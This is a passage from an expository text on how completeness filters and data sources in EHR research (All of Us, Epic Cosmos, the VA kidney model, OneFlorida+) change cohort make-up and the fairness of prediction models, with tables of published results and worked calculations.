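Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, examined which racial and ethnic groups the filters remove. They ran 19 filters, one at a time, on almost 12 million patients in four databases. Two were hospital databases, from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Columbia University in New York. The others were All of Us and UK Biobank, national research programmes whose participants chose to enrol. This table gives the share of patients left after ten of the filters, calculated from the study's counts:

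| Requirement | Cedars-Sinai | Columbia | All of Us | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 95.6% | 95.1% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| Age and sex recorded | 99.9% | 84.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Address or postcode | 45.4% | 56.5% | 100% | 29.5% |
| Any diagnosis | 41.3% | 72.4% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Diagnosis at age 18 or over | 40.3% | 60.2% | 88.5% | 45.8% |
| Any medication | 32.7% | 35.3% | 83.5% | 73.4% |
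| Any outpatient visit | 73.5% | 40.6% | 99.7% | 45.8% |
| 1 week of observation | 55.6% | 70.1% | 1.8% | 44.5% |
| 1 year of observation | 43.0% | 57.3% | 0.9% | 44.1% |
| 6 years of observation | 18.2% | 44.3% | 0.7% | 43.2% |

The published percentages differ slightly for two entries, most noticeably for medications in UK Biobank, where the paper prints 77.4%.

Apart from the age limits, which are meant to select part of the population, the filter that removed the most patients varied by database. It was the six-year observation requirement at Cedars-Sinai and in All of Us, the medication requirement at Columbia, and the address requirement in UK Biobank. The age limits use the patient's age at a recorded diagnosis, so the "18 or over" filter also excludes adults without any diagnosis. At Cedars-Sinai, that filter leaves almost the same number of people as the diagnosis filter.

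Some of the numbers probably reflect how a database was assembled more than how people use health care. In UK Biobank, requiring at least one week of observation keeps 44.5% of participants, and requiring at least six years keeps 43.2%. The most likely explanation is that researchers had dated clinic records for a little under half of the participants, and that nearly all of these records cover many years. In All of Us, 99.7% of participants have an outpatient visit and 83.5% have a medication, yet fewer than 2% have at least a week of observation. It is hard to believe that 98% had less than a week of contact with health care, so the program's observation dates may be faulty or mean something else.

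The groups that lost most also differed:

| Database | Patients | Race unknown | Known racial group most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedars-Sinai | 4,031,307 | 35.9% | Black |
| Columbia | 7,121,848 | 60.0% | American Indian or Alaska Native, then Black |
| All of Us | 287,012 | 19.4% | Asian, especially under observation filters |
| UK Biobank | 502,364 | 0.4% | Black |

At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. As the required observation period grew longer, the gap in retention between White patients and every other racial group widened. At Columbia, American Indian and Alaska Native patients were the most affected under 18 filters, and Black patients were second under 16, but the paper's abstract lists Columbia among the databases where Black patients were most affected. The discussion also says that Hispanic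 patients had less data than non-Hispanic patients in every database, but at Columbia, 10 of the 19 filters removed a larger share of non-Hispanic patients.

These counts of significant results show how often a difference appeared, not how large it was, and with so many patients even tiny differences are significant. At Cedars-Sinai, Black patients make up 15.8% of Black and White patients combined. If a filter kept 400,000 of these patients and the Black share fell to 15.5%, the change would be about five standard errors, far beyond chance. But a filter that passed 17.0% of White patients and 16.6% of Black patients would be enough to produce it. The study is good evidence that completeness filters are not racially neutral, but weaker evidence that every one of these differences would matter to a model.

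At both hospitals, filtering shrank the group of patients with unknown race or ethnicity more than almost any known group. Patients who visit only once are likely to lack a race label, and they fail any filter that requires a second visit. A filter can therefore make a cohort's race labels look much more complete by removing the patients who lack them.

Acitores Cortina and colleagues conclude that All of Us kept nearly its original mix of groups, and that a diverse and complete dataset is therefore possible. This is a fair reading for most of the filters. But All of Us recruits participants, many of them from under-represented groups, so a hospital might not get the same result from routine records. The observation filters also leave only a few thousand people, which is a poor basis for any conclusion about balance.

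### Sixty-four versions of one COVID-19 cohort

Acitores Cortina and colleagues counted patients but didn't train a model on what was left. Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cohort Selection Criteria*, did. They used N3C, the national pool of COVID-19 records, to predict which adults in hospital with COVID-19 would die there. The models used measurements and medical devices from the first 48 hours of the stay. The team varied six choices:

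| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to identify COVID-19 | Laboratory test or diagnosis code |
| How to identify a hospital stay | Search for words such as "inpatient", or N3C's own variable |
| Earliest positive test that counts | 7 or 10 days before admission |
| Admission time | Require an exact time, or keep everyone |
| Provider identifier | Require one, or keep everyone |
| Location identifier | Require one, or keep everyone |

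The first four choices give 2⁴ = 16 cohorts, and all six give 2⁶ = 64. For each cohort, the team trained three types of model and tested them on every cohort in the same set, which makes 256 pairs for the smaller set and 4,096 for the larger one. These are the ranges of AUROC across the 16 cohorts for two of the models:

| Patients tested | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70–0.77 | 0.63–0.86 |
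| Black | 0.68–0.74 | 0.63–0.75 |
| White | 0.70–0.73 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Asian | 0.74–0.80 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.70–0.77 | 0.67–0.78 |

Across the 64 cohorts, the performance of gradient boosting for Asian patients ranged from 0.50 (guessing) to 0.97 (nearly perfect). These extremes are more likely to come from small test groups than from real changes in the model.

The admission time rule had the most consistent influence across the 16 cohorts. In the larger set, requiring a provider identifier also mattered, and the ranking of the choices varied by model type. The admission rule affects both who is in the cohort and what data the model receives about them. If a patient arrives at 11 p.m. and the record has only a date, two calendar days contain 25 hours of care instead of 48.

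The effect on gaps between groups is less clear. For logistic regression, the ranges for Black and White patients show that White patients could have been 5 points ahead in one cohort and Black patients 4 points ahead in another, but the two groups' extremes may not come from the same cohort. On measures that compare how often the model predicts death in each group, results were fairly similar for men and women but differed more among racial, ethnic and age groups. Haghighathoseini and colleagues treat the results for small groups as descriptive and report no confidence intervals because resampling was too slow on such large data.

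The published ranges are also inconsistent. The 16 cohorts should be among the 64, so the range for the larger set should include the range for the smaller one. But the random forest model's overall AUROC was 0.70 to 0.84 across the 16 cohorts and 0.66 to 0.78 across the 64. The general finding that reasonable cohort rules can change a model's measured performance is believable, but I would put little weight on any single number.

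### A restriction that improved risk estimates

In *Cohort design and natural language processing to reduce bias*, Khurshid, Reeder and colleagues (2022) make the best case for restricting a cohort. They started with more than 3.6 million people who had visited a clinic at Mass General Brigham, a New England hospital group. They kept the 520,868 adults who had two primary care visits between one and three years apart, and began follow-up at the second visit. People in regular primary care have check-ups when they are well, so their records depend less on illness.

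The comparison groups were "convenience samples" from the same hospitals, which included everyone with the data needed to calculate a risk score, whether or not they had regular primary care. The samples compared with them also required certain values on record, plus a continuing relationship with a doctor.

Khurshid and colleagues used an established score to predict heart attack or stroke within ten years. It ranked patients about equally well in both samples, but its predicted risks were closer to the observed rates among the primary care patients. These are the average differences between predicted and observed risk:

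| Group | Regular primary care | Convenience sample |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 1.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Black women | 3.0 points | 4.6 points |
| White men | 2.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Black men | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |

The improvement for Black men could be due to chance. A score for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, also had a smaller error among the primary care patients than in the convenience sample (2.8 points against 3.6). A fairness audit would have found better predictions for everyone in the primary care cohort, but almost the same differences between racial groups. The error was 1.2 points larger for Black women than for White women in that cohort, and 1.4 points larger in the convenience sample.

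Part of the improvement may come from when follow-up began. In the convenience samples, new diagnoses of heart attack and stroke jumped soon after follow-up started, probably because doctors were recording old disease for the first time, as Northside did with Marsh's diabetes. Starting follow-up at the second visit gives doctors time to record old disease beforehand.

The primary care cohort also had fewer missing values because the team trained a language model to find height, weight and blood pressure in doctors' notes, not because of the visit rule. This raised the share of patients with all these measurements from 54.9% to 68.8%. Without the recovered values, the heart attack and stroke analysis would have lost a quarter of its patients. Searching the notes is often a better first step than a filter because it fills gaps without removing patients.

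The calibration results also warrant caution. Khurshid and colleagues took poor calibration as probable evidence of a biased sample, because these scores had worked fairly well in community studies. But a cohort in regular primary care may simply resemble the people in those studies more closely. Such a cohort is useful for testing the scores but may not represent everyone the hospitals treat. The team also acknowledges that people with regular primary care are more likely to have insurance.

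### When a filter reduces bias and when it creates it

A filter helps when it removes people whose outcomes the hospital would have missed and keeps people with the same risk as those it removes, but it does harm when whether a patient passes depends on their risk. Suppose a group has 500 patients, of whom 100 have the outcome. Half of the patients are regulars, and the hospital records all of their outcomes. The other half mostly go elsewhere, and the hospital records only 40% of their outcomes.

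| | True rate | Recorded rate, no filter | Recorded rate, regular patients only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves have a 20% risk | 20% | 14% | 20% |
| Regular patients have a 30% risk, the others 10% | 20% | 17% | 30% |

The filter gives the right answer in the first case, but in the second it replaces an error of 3 points with an error of 10. As with other missing values, which case applies can't be determined from the warehouse data alone.

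Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared results from a pneumonia cohort with a carefully checked reference. Mistakes about a minority of patients substantially changed the estimated death rate. Narrowing the cohort brought the result closer to the reference, but the team warned that a much narrower cohort could have its own hard-to-estimate biases.

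Filters can also hide a model's unfairness. In the invented audit in the first section, the model caught 70 of 100 cases in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. The cases it missed may well have been patients whose records were too thin for it to detect them. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the caught cases in both groups, 80% of the missed cases in A, and only half of the missed cases in B, where people have more trouble getting appointments. The true positive rate becomes 63/87 = 72% in A and 54/74 = 73% in B. The ten-point gap has disappeared, although the model is the same and still misses the patients the filter removed.

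Filters also differ in whether they use records from before or after the prediction. Khurshid and colleagues' rule uses only visits up to the start of follow-up, so a hospital could apply it to a patient today. A rule requiring six years of records after a prediction would drop anyone who died or moved away sooner, and a doctor could not know at the time of prediction who would meet it. A hospital that uses a rule based on past visits should also limit the model to patients who meet the rule, or test the model separately on those who don't. Researchers can instead filter by a score that estimates EHR continuity, as some have done with the OneFlorida+ network, or reweight the remaining patients to resemble the full group.

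### Flow diagrams that show who was removed

Most clinical papers include a diagram showing how many patients remained after each exclusion. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents a free Python package that adds the make-up of the group at each step. The package takes the original data and a list of exclusions, then plots the distribution of age, race, insurance or any other variable the researcher chooses, with missing values as a separate category.

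To measure each change, the package calculates a standardized mean difference. For a characteristic that a patient either has or lacks, it is

(p₁ − p₂) / √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 2},

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after the exclusion. A small-sample correction is then applied. Ellen and colleagues suggest that a difference above 0.1 in either direction may be meaningful, though the right limit depends on the study.

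The paper's main example is a hypothetical study of whether troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, predicts death from sepsis in patients without known heart disease. It uses eICU, the database from more than 200 US hospitals. Excluding patients with known heart disease and then selecting those with sepsis leaves 17,161 people, with almost the same racial mix as before. Requiring a troponin result leaves 1,094. Their average age is 69.1, up from 64.6, and 85.3% are White, up from 78.0%.

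The shares of each group that survive this last step are more striking:

| Group | Before | After | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13,387 | 933 | 7.0% |
| African American | 1,810 | 102 | 5.6% |
| Asian | 333 | 10 | 3.0% |
| Hispanic | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |

The package reports a difference of 0.2 for the change in racial makeup, which researchers conventionally call small. Yet the Hispanic share of the cohort fell by about three-quarters, and the 11 Hispanic patients who remain are too few to audit a model on. Doctors may order troponin tests more readily for some groups, and hospitals with different patients may also differ in how often they measure or report troponin. The diagram can't separate these explanations.

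A second example, from MIMIC-IV, appears much milder because the excluded group is small. The team keeps each patient's first ICU stay, then drops 4,006 of the 65,366 patients because they stayed less than 12 hours or have no result for creatinine, a measure of kidney function. ICU mortality falls from 7.5% to 6.7%, a standardized difference of 0.03. The number of deaths falls from 4,881 to 4,138, so about 18% of the excluded patients died. Comparing the cohort before and after an exclusion can therefore miss a serious problem, and researchers should also compare the patients they dropped with those they kept.

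Researchers using Equiflow still have to choose a remedy, and its flow diagram shows only the variables they select. The diagram starts with patients already in the database, so it can't show how they differ from people who never came for care.

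## Size and representativeness: the Veterans Affairs kidney model and Epic Cosmos

Some teams filter a cohort in the hope of making its data more complete, which leaves fewer patients. Others collect very large numbers of records in the hope that gaps will matter less, but a larger sample reduces only random error, not selection bias. Suppose 10% of a population has a disease. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates this rate with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points, and a random sample of a million lowers it to 0.03 points. But if 12% of the people who reach a database have the disease, the estimate will approach 12%, not 10%, as the database grows.

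People also mean different things when they call a database representative. It may match a population's make-up, so that a group forming 6% of the population forms 6% of the data. It may cover the population's range, with enough people from every group to learn from, even if the proportions are wrong. Or its patients, care and record-keeping may resemble those at the hospital that will run the model. *Computational strategic recruitment for representation and coverage* (2025), a study of the All of Us programme, treats make-up and range as separate goals for recruitment.

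These goals can conflict. About 6% of US veterans in hospital are women, and about 0.6% of those women develop a severe kidney injury. A sample of 10,000 that matched this make-up would include 600 women, about four of them with a severe injury. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would include about 30 women with a severe injury, but it would no longer match the population.

### A kidney model trained on veterans

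Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors usually detect from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. In 2019 Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, published a model in *Nature* that predicted every six hours whether a hospital patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The model's results were the best published at that point. According to the review *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* (2021), it had an AUROC of 0.921 and predicted 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that went on to need dialysis.

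About 94% of the patients were men. The model caught 56.0% of episodes in men and 44.8% in women (Cao, 2024, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*). That gap is concerning, but it doesn't prove that the model had learned too little about women. Women veterans have kidney injuries less often than men, so their predicted risks should be lower. If the same alarm threshold applies to everyone, a smaller share of women's cases will usually reach it, even if every prediction is accurate.

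DeepMind's model was not public, so Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built an approximation of it for *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*. Because the VA's research computers lacked the graphics processors needed to train a deep network efficiently, the team copied a simpler version, made up of many small decision trees, from the DeepMind paper. They trained it on 178,453 veterans, of whom 10,083 were women, and tested it on another 55,746 veterans and on 99,248 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where half the patients are women.

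The team then extended the model. They kept its 160 rounds of trees and added ten more, fitted to a separate set of 33,077 Michigan stays. Cao gives the AUROC of both versions by sex:

| Outcome within 48 hours | Tested at | Original: women | Original: men | Extended: women | Extended: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury | VA | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.789 | 0.818 |
| | Michigan | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.849 |
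| Stage 2 or worse | VA | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.743 | 0.760 |
| | Michigan | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.814 | 0.824 |
| Stage 3 or worse | VA | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.691 | 0.828 |
| | Michigan | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| Dialysis | VA | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.893 | 0.939 |
| | Michigan | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.930 |

Stage 2 means creatinine has at least doubled, and stage 3 means it has more than tripled or reached 4 mg/dL. The original model's overall AUROC for any injury among veterans was 0.820, well below the 0.889 DeepMind reported for its own tree model. The study is therefore better evidence about this kind of model than about DeepMind's model in particular.

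The University of Michigan's account of the study, *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, says the original model did worse for women in both places. This is true of severe injuries, but for any injury, the model ranked risk at Michigan slightly more accurately among women than among men.

The AUROC also misses a difference in calibration. Cao measured this with the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins and averages the distance between predicted and observed risk:

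expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |observed rate in bin b − predicted risk in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in a bin and N is the total. For any injury among veterans, the error was 0.43 points for women and 0.21 for men. Only 2.0% of the predictions for women were followed by an injury, compared with 3.6% for men. The error was thus about a fifth of the women's actual rate but only 6% of the men's, and the model mostly overstated women's risk.

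### What the extra training repaired

The ten new rounds of trees narrowed the gap between men and women at Michigan from 6.4 points to 3.0 for stage 3 injuries. The largest improvement was for injuries of stage 2 or worse, where the AUROC rose by about 16 points for both women and men and the gap between them barely changed. The original model had fitted Michigan's patients of both sexes poorly, and a small amount of local data fixed most of that. The extension also made predictions of dialysis slightly worse for both sexes.

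Retraining also changed the results by race. Cao reports no differences between racial groups and suggests that the VA's relatively high share of Black patients, about 20%, may be the reason. For stage 3 injuries at Michigan, however, the original model had an AUROC of 0.819 for Black patients and 0.793 for White patients, while the extended model had 0.852 and 0.876. The AUROC rose for both groups, but it rose much more for White patients and ended higher for them. The Michigan training data was balanced by sex, the characteristic that prompted the retraining, but 83% of its patients were White and only 10% were Black.

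### Why headcount did not explain the gap

For a rare outcome, the number of cases in a group matters much more than the size of the database. The VA data included ten thousand women, but only 94 women in the whole cohort had a stage 3 injury, and roughly 60 of them would have been in the training data. The Michigan training data was less than a fifth of the size but had about 240 hospital stays in which a woman had such an injury.

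A shortage of women's cases does not seem to be the whole problem. Training on women's cases from Michigan helped women there, but among veterans the gap between men and women for stage 3 kidney injuries rose from 12.8 points to 13.8.

Women veterans were on average three years older than the women at Michigan, and 59% were White compared with 81%. To test whether such differences explained the model's worse performance for women veterans, Cao resampled the Michigan women until their average age and their shares of White patients, severe kidney disease and heart failure resembled those of women veterans. The extended model's AUROC for stage 3 injuries was 0.856 in this matched group, almost the same as for all Michigan women, compared with 0.691 for women veterans. In the university's account, Cao says patient characteristics "wasn't the only reason" for the gap. The dissertation considers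 differences in care at the VA the more likely cause. For example, if doctors there order creatinine tests less often for women, the model would have fewer early signs of injury to use, and the records would contain fewer injuries.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The team matched the women on four characteristics but measured one of them, heart failure, differently at each site, looking in the year before admission at the VA and in the current stay at Michigan. The extended model had also trained on Michigan patients, which gave it an advantage with any group of women there, matched or not. The women added to its training data were not veterans, and although adding them didn't help women veterans, adding more women veterans might have.

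Chance is another possible explanation, as Cao acknowledges. The test for women veterans had 88 six-hour periods followed by a stage 3 injury, but several of these can come from the same woman. Judging by the whole cohort, they came from about 20 women. The published 95% interval for their AUROC, 0.652 to 0.770, was calculated as if the periods were independent. If each woman's predictions were right or wrong together, the interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 0.59 to 0.83, and almost reach the men's 0.839. With so few cases, a one-point increase in the gap is not evidence that retraining made things worse.

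The model's training data matched the make-up of patients at the VA, where the model would have been used. It could still have served women there poorly, because the data included so few of their severe kidney injuries.

### Differences from one hospital to the next

A model can fail at some sites even inside the system that produced its data. Across the VA's own hospitals, the original model's AUROC for any injury ranged from 0.615 to 0.985. Some of that spread must come from hospitals with few patients, but the average of 0.820 may not describe any particular hospital.

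Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, had already studied this problem in six PCORnet health systems. They trained a kidney injury model at one system and tested it at the other five. They concluded that a model is likely to perform worse at a new site because risk factors differ between populations. All five test sites had lower rates of kidney injury than the original site, but three had higher rates of moderate or severe injury. One site seemed to document ethnicity poorly, so an auditor could not have made the same comparisons there as at the other sites.

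*Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (2026) notes that several models have exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 on the data used to develop them, but that reviews still find few tests at outside hospitals and too little attention to calibration.

### Who is in Epic Cosmos

Epic Cosmos pools the records of organisations that use Epic's software and choose to contribute. *Phenotypic prevalence of obesity and metabolic syndrome* (2022) reported over 140 million patients. *Advancing Real-World Evidence Generation* (Howat, Martell and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now has more than 300 million from over 330 organisations. Almost all the patients are in the United States, with small numbers from Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia. The contributors range from academic medical centres to small rural hospitals, and *Contemporary national trends in the management of admissions for pulmonary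 embolism* (2026) counts more than 1,626 hospitals and 37,700 clinics.

Cosmos joins a patient's records across organisations when Epic's exchange network has already matched them. If Northside and Lakeview both use Epic and contribute to Cosmos, Elena Marsh's diabetes and her heart failure admission could appear in one history. If Lakeview uses another vendor's software, Cosmos has the same gap as Northside's warehouse. For 63% of patients, Cosmos has data from only one organisation.

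In 2021, 31% of US hospitals used Epic's software, and these hospitals had 42% of hospital beds, according to the 2022 obesity study. The average Epic hospital therefore had about 1.6 times as many beds as the average hospital that didn't use Epic, so patients of small hospitals were probably less likely to be in the data.

Howat and colleagues compared the US patients in Cosmos with census figures and judged the two similar. These are some of the results:

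| | Cosmos | US Census |
|---|---|---|
| White | 73.1% | 75.4% |
| Black | 16.3% | 16.4% |
| Asian | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Other race | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Hispanic | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| Female | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| Youngest age band (0–15) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Aged 75 or over | 13.7% | 6.7% |

The match with the census is close for sex and for Black patients. But the share of Asian patients is little more than half the census figure, and the share of American Indian and Alaska Native patients is less than half. These percentages exclude patients whose label is missing, which is 14.7% of patients for race and 20.3% for ethnicity. To close the gap for Asian patients, about 30% of those without a recorded race would have to be Asian, which seems unlikely. Some Asian patients may instead be in the "other" category, which is nearly six times as large as in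 the census.

Cosmos appears to contain more patients aged 75 or over than there are people of that age in the US. If 13.7% of its 298 million US patients are in that age group, it has about 41 million of them, but the census percentages imply a national total of only about 22 million. Most of the excess must be people whose deaths were not recorded in Cosmos, or who appear more than once because their records were not linked. Cosmos therefore has fewer living patients than patient records, and the surplus is greatest at the ages when people are most likely to need a hospital.

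The census comparison also considers one characteristic at a time, so a database could have the right share of Black patients and the right share of children but very few Black children. The All of Us study avoids this by using census counts for each combination of age, sex, race, ethnicity and location. Even if a whole database matches the census, a cohort drawn from it may not match the corresponding national population. Among 1.6 million Cosmos patients with newly diagnosed cancer, *Epidemiology of Cancer‐Associated Venous Thromboembolism Across the United States* (2026) found too many White patients and too few Asian and Hispanic patients relative to national estimates. Weighting the data to census totals can correct some of these imbalances, but not the absence of a group from the data.

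### Models that generate a patient's future

In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models, first called Comet and now Curiosity, on Cosmos. The models work somewhat like language models, but with medical events in place of words. Each diagnosis, test result or prescription becomes one or more tokens, and the model learns to predict the next token in a patient's history. To estimate a risk, it generates many possible futures for the patient. If heart failure occurs in 9 of 60 simulated futures, the predicted risk is 15%. The history begins with tokens for the patient's sex, race and age, so the model's predictions can depend on them.

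The training data included only 118 million of the 300 million patients in Cosmos. Patients needed two face-to-face encounters within two years, a completeness filter meant to remove people who get their main care elsewhere. They also had to be at least 18 on 1 January 2012. Taken literally, this age rule means that everyone was at least 31 when the data ended in April 2025, so the model could learn about 20-year-olds only from records up to 2014.

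The latest version, described in *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), used a wider population of 191 million patients, including 49 million children, but still leaves out more than a third of Cosmos. Of the 191 million, 117 million are White, 27 million Black, 8.1 million Asian and 2.0 million American Indian or Alaska Native, while 25.8 million have no specified race. These figures count only the first race listed for each patient, so Marsh would count as Asian or White depending on which the clerk entered first.

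The paper reports performance by age. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Age | Readmission within 30 days | New asthma | Asthma attack | Sickle cell crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 28 days | 0.718 | – | – | – |
| 2–5 years | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.848 | 0.847 |
| 6–11 years | 0.843 | 0.783 | 0.852 | 0.820 |
| 12–17 years | 0.841 | 0.742 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 18 and over | 0.799 | 0.769 | 0.834 | 0.915 |

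For asthma, the model ranks children about as well as adults. It does clearly worse for children with sickle cell disease and for newborns, who have almost no medical history. A lower AUROC doesn't always mean a worse model, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank. Adults with sickle cell disease may be easier to rank than children because they differ more in how often they have had a crisis. Checking calibration by age would help show whether the model is worse for children or their risks are just more similar.

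### The audit that nobody has published

Neither paper reports results by race or sex, and no separate fairness audit of these models appears to have been published. Waxler and colleagues said they did not examine performance or calibration within subpopulations and left this to future work. Fifteen months later, Nagarathnam and colleagues still listed validation across patient subgroups as future work. The match between Cosmos and the census cannot replace subgroup testing, because the kidney model's data also matched the population it came from.

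The database has more than enough patients to audit the latest model in smaller racial groups. The model's test set includes about 197,000 American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 80,000 Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients. But simulation takes a lot of computation, so the team evaluated most disease and mortality predictions on samples of about 5,000 people. A random sample of that size would include around 50 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The team added patients to bring the number with the outcome to 500, but only about five of those 500 would be from this group if the outcome were equally common in all groups. An auditor would need to draw several thousand patients from each group separately.

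The auditor would also have to check for selection among the model's simulated futures. Each future has a maximum length, and the team discards those that still fall short of the target date after several attempts to extend them. Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that this disproportionately removes futures with many events. Such futures are more common for people who are very ill or who attend a hospital that keeps detailed records. If one racial group has denser records than another, the predictions for that group will rest on a less complete set of futures, and its results could look different for that reason alone.

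Even an audit of the whole test set would reveal little about the model's performance at any one hospital. Waxler and colleagues assigned patients to training or testing at random, so the same health systems supplied both sets, and no test measured performance at hospitals outside the training data. Epic limits Cosmos and the tools built on it to organisations that contribute data, which should reduce the mismatch between the training data and the patients at hospitals using those tools. But the kidney model's performance varied widely among VA hospitals that had all contributed to its training. Researchers with access to individual Cosmos records can see a patient's state but no more precise location, and they can't link those records to outside files on individual patients. A hospital that wants to know how the model performs for its own patients will have to test it on its own records.

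## OneFlorida+: how much of a patient's care one network sees

OneFlorida+ is a research network that pools records from hospitals and clinics across Florida and links many of those records to insurance claims. Researchers can use the claims to measure how much care the records miss, which they can't do in Cosmos. According to PCORnet's *Network Spotlight*, the network had 4.4 million patients in 2024, and its partners now include hospitals as far away as Minnesota and California.

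### How claims reveal care given elsewhere

The network links patients to their insurance files without hospitals sending names to its central database. Software at each partner converts identifying details into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same details, and the coordinating centre matches the codes. *The OneFlorida Data Trust* (Hogan, Shenkman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the database held 17.2 million people, of whom 9.9 million had hospital or clinic records, 9 million had claims, and only 1.7 million had both.

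Between 97% and 99% of the links were correct, but the software found only about three-quarters of the true links. Most patients with a missed link drop out of any linked study. The error is worse when a patient uses two hospitals in the network but only one hospital's record links to the claims, because visits to the other hospital then look like care outside the network. If mismatched names break more links in some communities, both errors will be more common there.

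Suppose Elena Marsh's insurer takes part. Her claims for the year from March list eight outpatient encounters, two at Northside and six at Lakeview, as well as the heart failure admission at Lakeview.

### Two scores for continuity

The usual measure of EHR continuity is the Mean Proportion of Encounters Captured (MPEC):

MPEC = (OE / OC + IE / IC) / 2,

where OE and OC are the outpatient encounters in the EHR and in the claims, and IE and IC are the inpatient ones. For Marsh, this gives (2/8 + 0/1) / 2 = 12.5%. Northside recorded two of her nine encounters, or 22%, but the formula gives her one admission as much weight as all eight outpatient visits. Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020), in *External Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Patients with High Data-Completeness*, chose this weighting on purpose, because researchers consider hospital diagnoses more complete and accurate than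 those from clinics.

The formula is undefined for anyone with no inpatient stays. Marsh's neighbour with the sprained wrist had only one visit, as an outpatient, so her outpatient share is 1/1 and her inpatient share is 0/0. If an analyst enters 0 for the inpatient share, her score is 50%, although nothing is missing from her record.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, with high continuity, use a replacement, the Harmonized Encounter Proportion Score (HEPS). It averages only the shares that exist:

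| Encounters in the claims | HEPS |
|---|---|
| Outpatient and inpatient | (OE / OC + IE / IC) / 2 |
| Outpatient only | OE / OC |
| Inpatient only | IE / IC |
| None | −1 (no score) |

The neighbour now scores 100%, and Marsh stays at 12.5%. This is an improvement, since most people are not admitted in a given year, but the score still changes abruptly when someone is. A patient with 40% of outpatient visits on record and no admissions scores 40%. After one admission to an outside hospital, the score falls to 20%. A study that keeps only patients above 30% would then exclude this patient, which is another reason to base a filter on records from before the prediction.

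### Massachusetts and North Carolina

Lin and colleagues measured MPEC in two hospital networks, one in Massachusetts (80,588 patients) and one in North Carolina (33,207 patients). They had linked both networks' records to Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In the first year after patients entered the study, MPEC averaged 27% in Massachusetts and 26% in North Carolina, and in later years it stayed between 21% and 26%. Both networks ran hospitals and many clinics, so a lack of services does not explain the low scores.

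Few researchers have claims data to link to the EHR, so the team built a model that predicts continuity from the EHR alone. It uses signs that a patient gets regular care in the network, such as check-ups, screening tests and repeated visits to the same doctor. The team developed the model in Massachusetts and tested it in North Carolina, where the network used a different vendor's software. In both places, it had an AUROC of 0.86 for identifying patients with an MPEC of at least 60%.

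The team then checked how well the EHR captured 40 diagnoses, drugs and outcomes that matter in studies of treatments. In North Carolina, among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted continuity, the EHR contained on average 60% of the cases of each item, counting a record in either source as a true case. For all other patients, the average was 17%. The EHR captured drugs less completely than diseases. Even in the top tenth of patients, it identified 54% of the people taking a given drug and 75% of those with a given disease.

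Lin and colleagues recommend restricting studies to the top fifth of patients, and they found that these patients were about as ill as the rest and only about a year younger. This is reassuring, because cruder completeness filters tend to select sicker patients. But the top fifth may still differ in racial mix, and a model that works for them may not work for the other four-fifths.

### A diabetes model moved between well-recorded and poorly recorded patients

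Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested this in OneFlorida+ in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity on prediction model fairness*. They trained models to predict a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes using patients with high continuity, patients with low continuity, or everyone, then tested each model on all three populations. The table below gives results for their broadest definition of diabetes, which relied on diagnosis codes and found 24,043 cases. The last three columns are false positive rates.

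| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High continuity | High continuity | 0.901 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| High continuity | Low continuity | 0.569 | 25.0% | 49.4% | 69.5% |
| High continuity | Everyone | 0.651 | 20.5% | 34.1% | 50.6% |
| Low continuity | High continuity | 0.600 | 28.7% | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| Low continuity | Low continuity | 0.795 | 7.5% | 21.2% | 12.4% |
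| Low continuity | Everyone | 0.748 | 11.8% | 36.8% | 31.5% |
| Everyone | High continuity | 0.860 | 5.6% | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Everyone | Low continuity | 0.788 | 7.7% | 21.0% | 16.6% |
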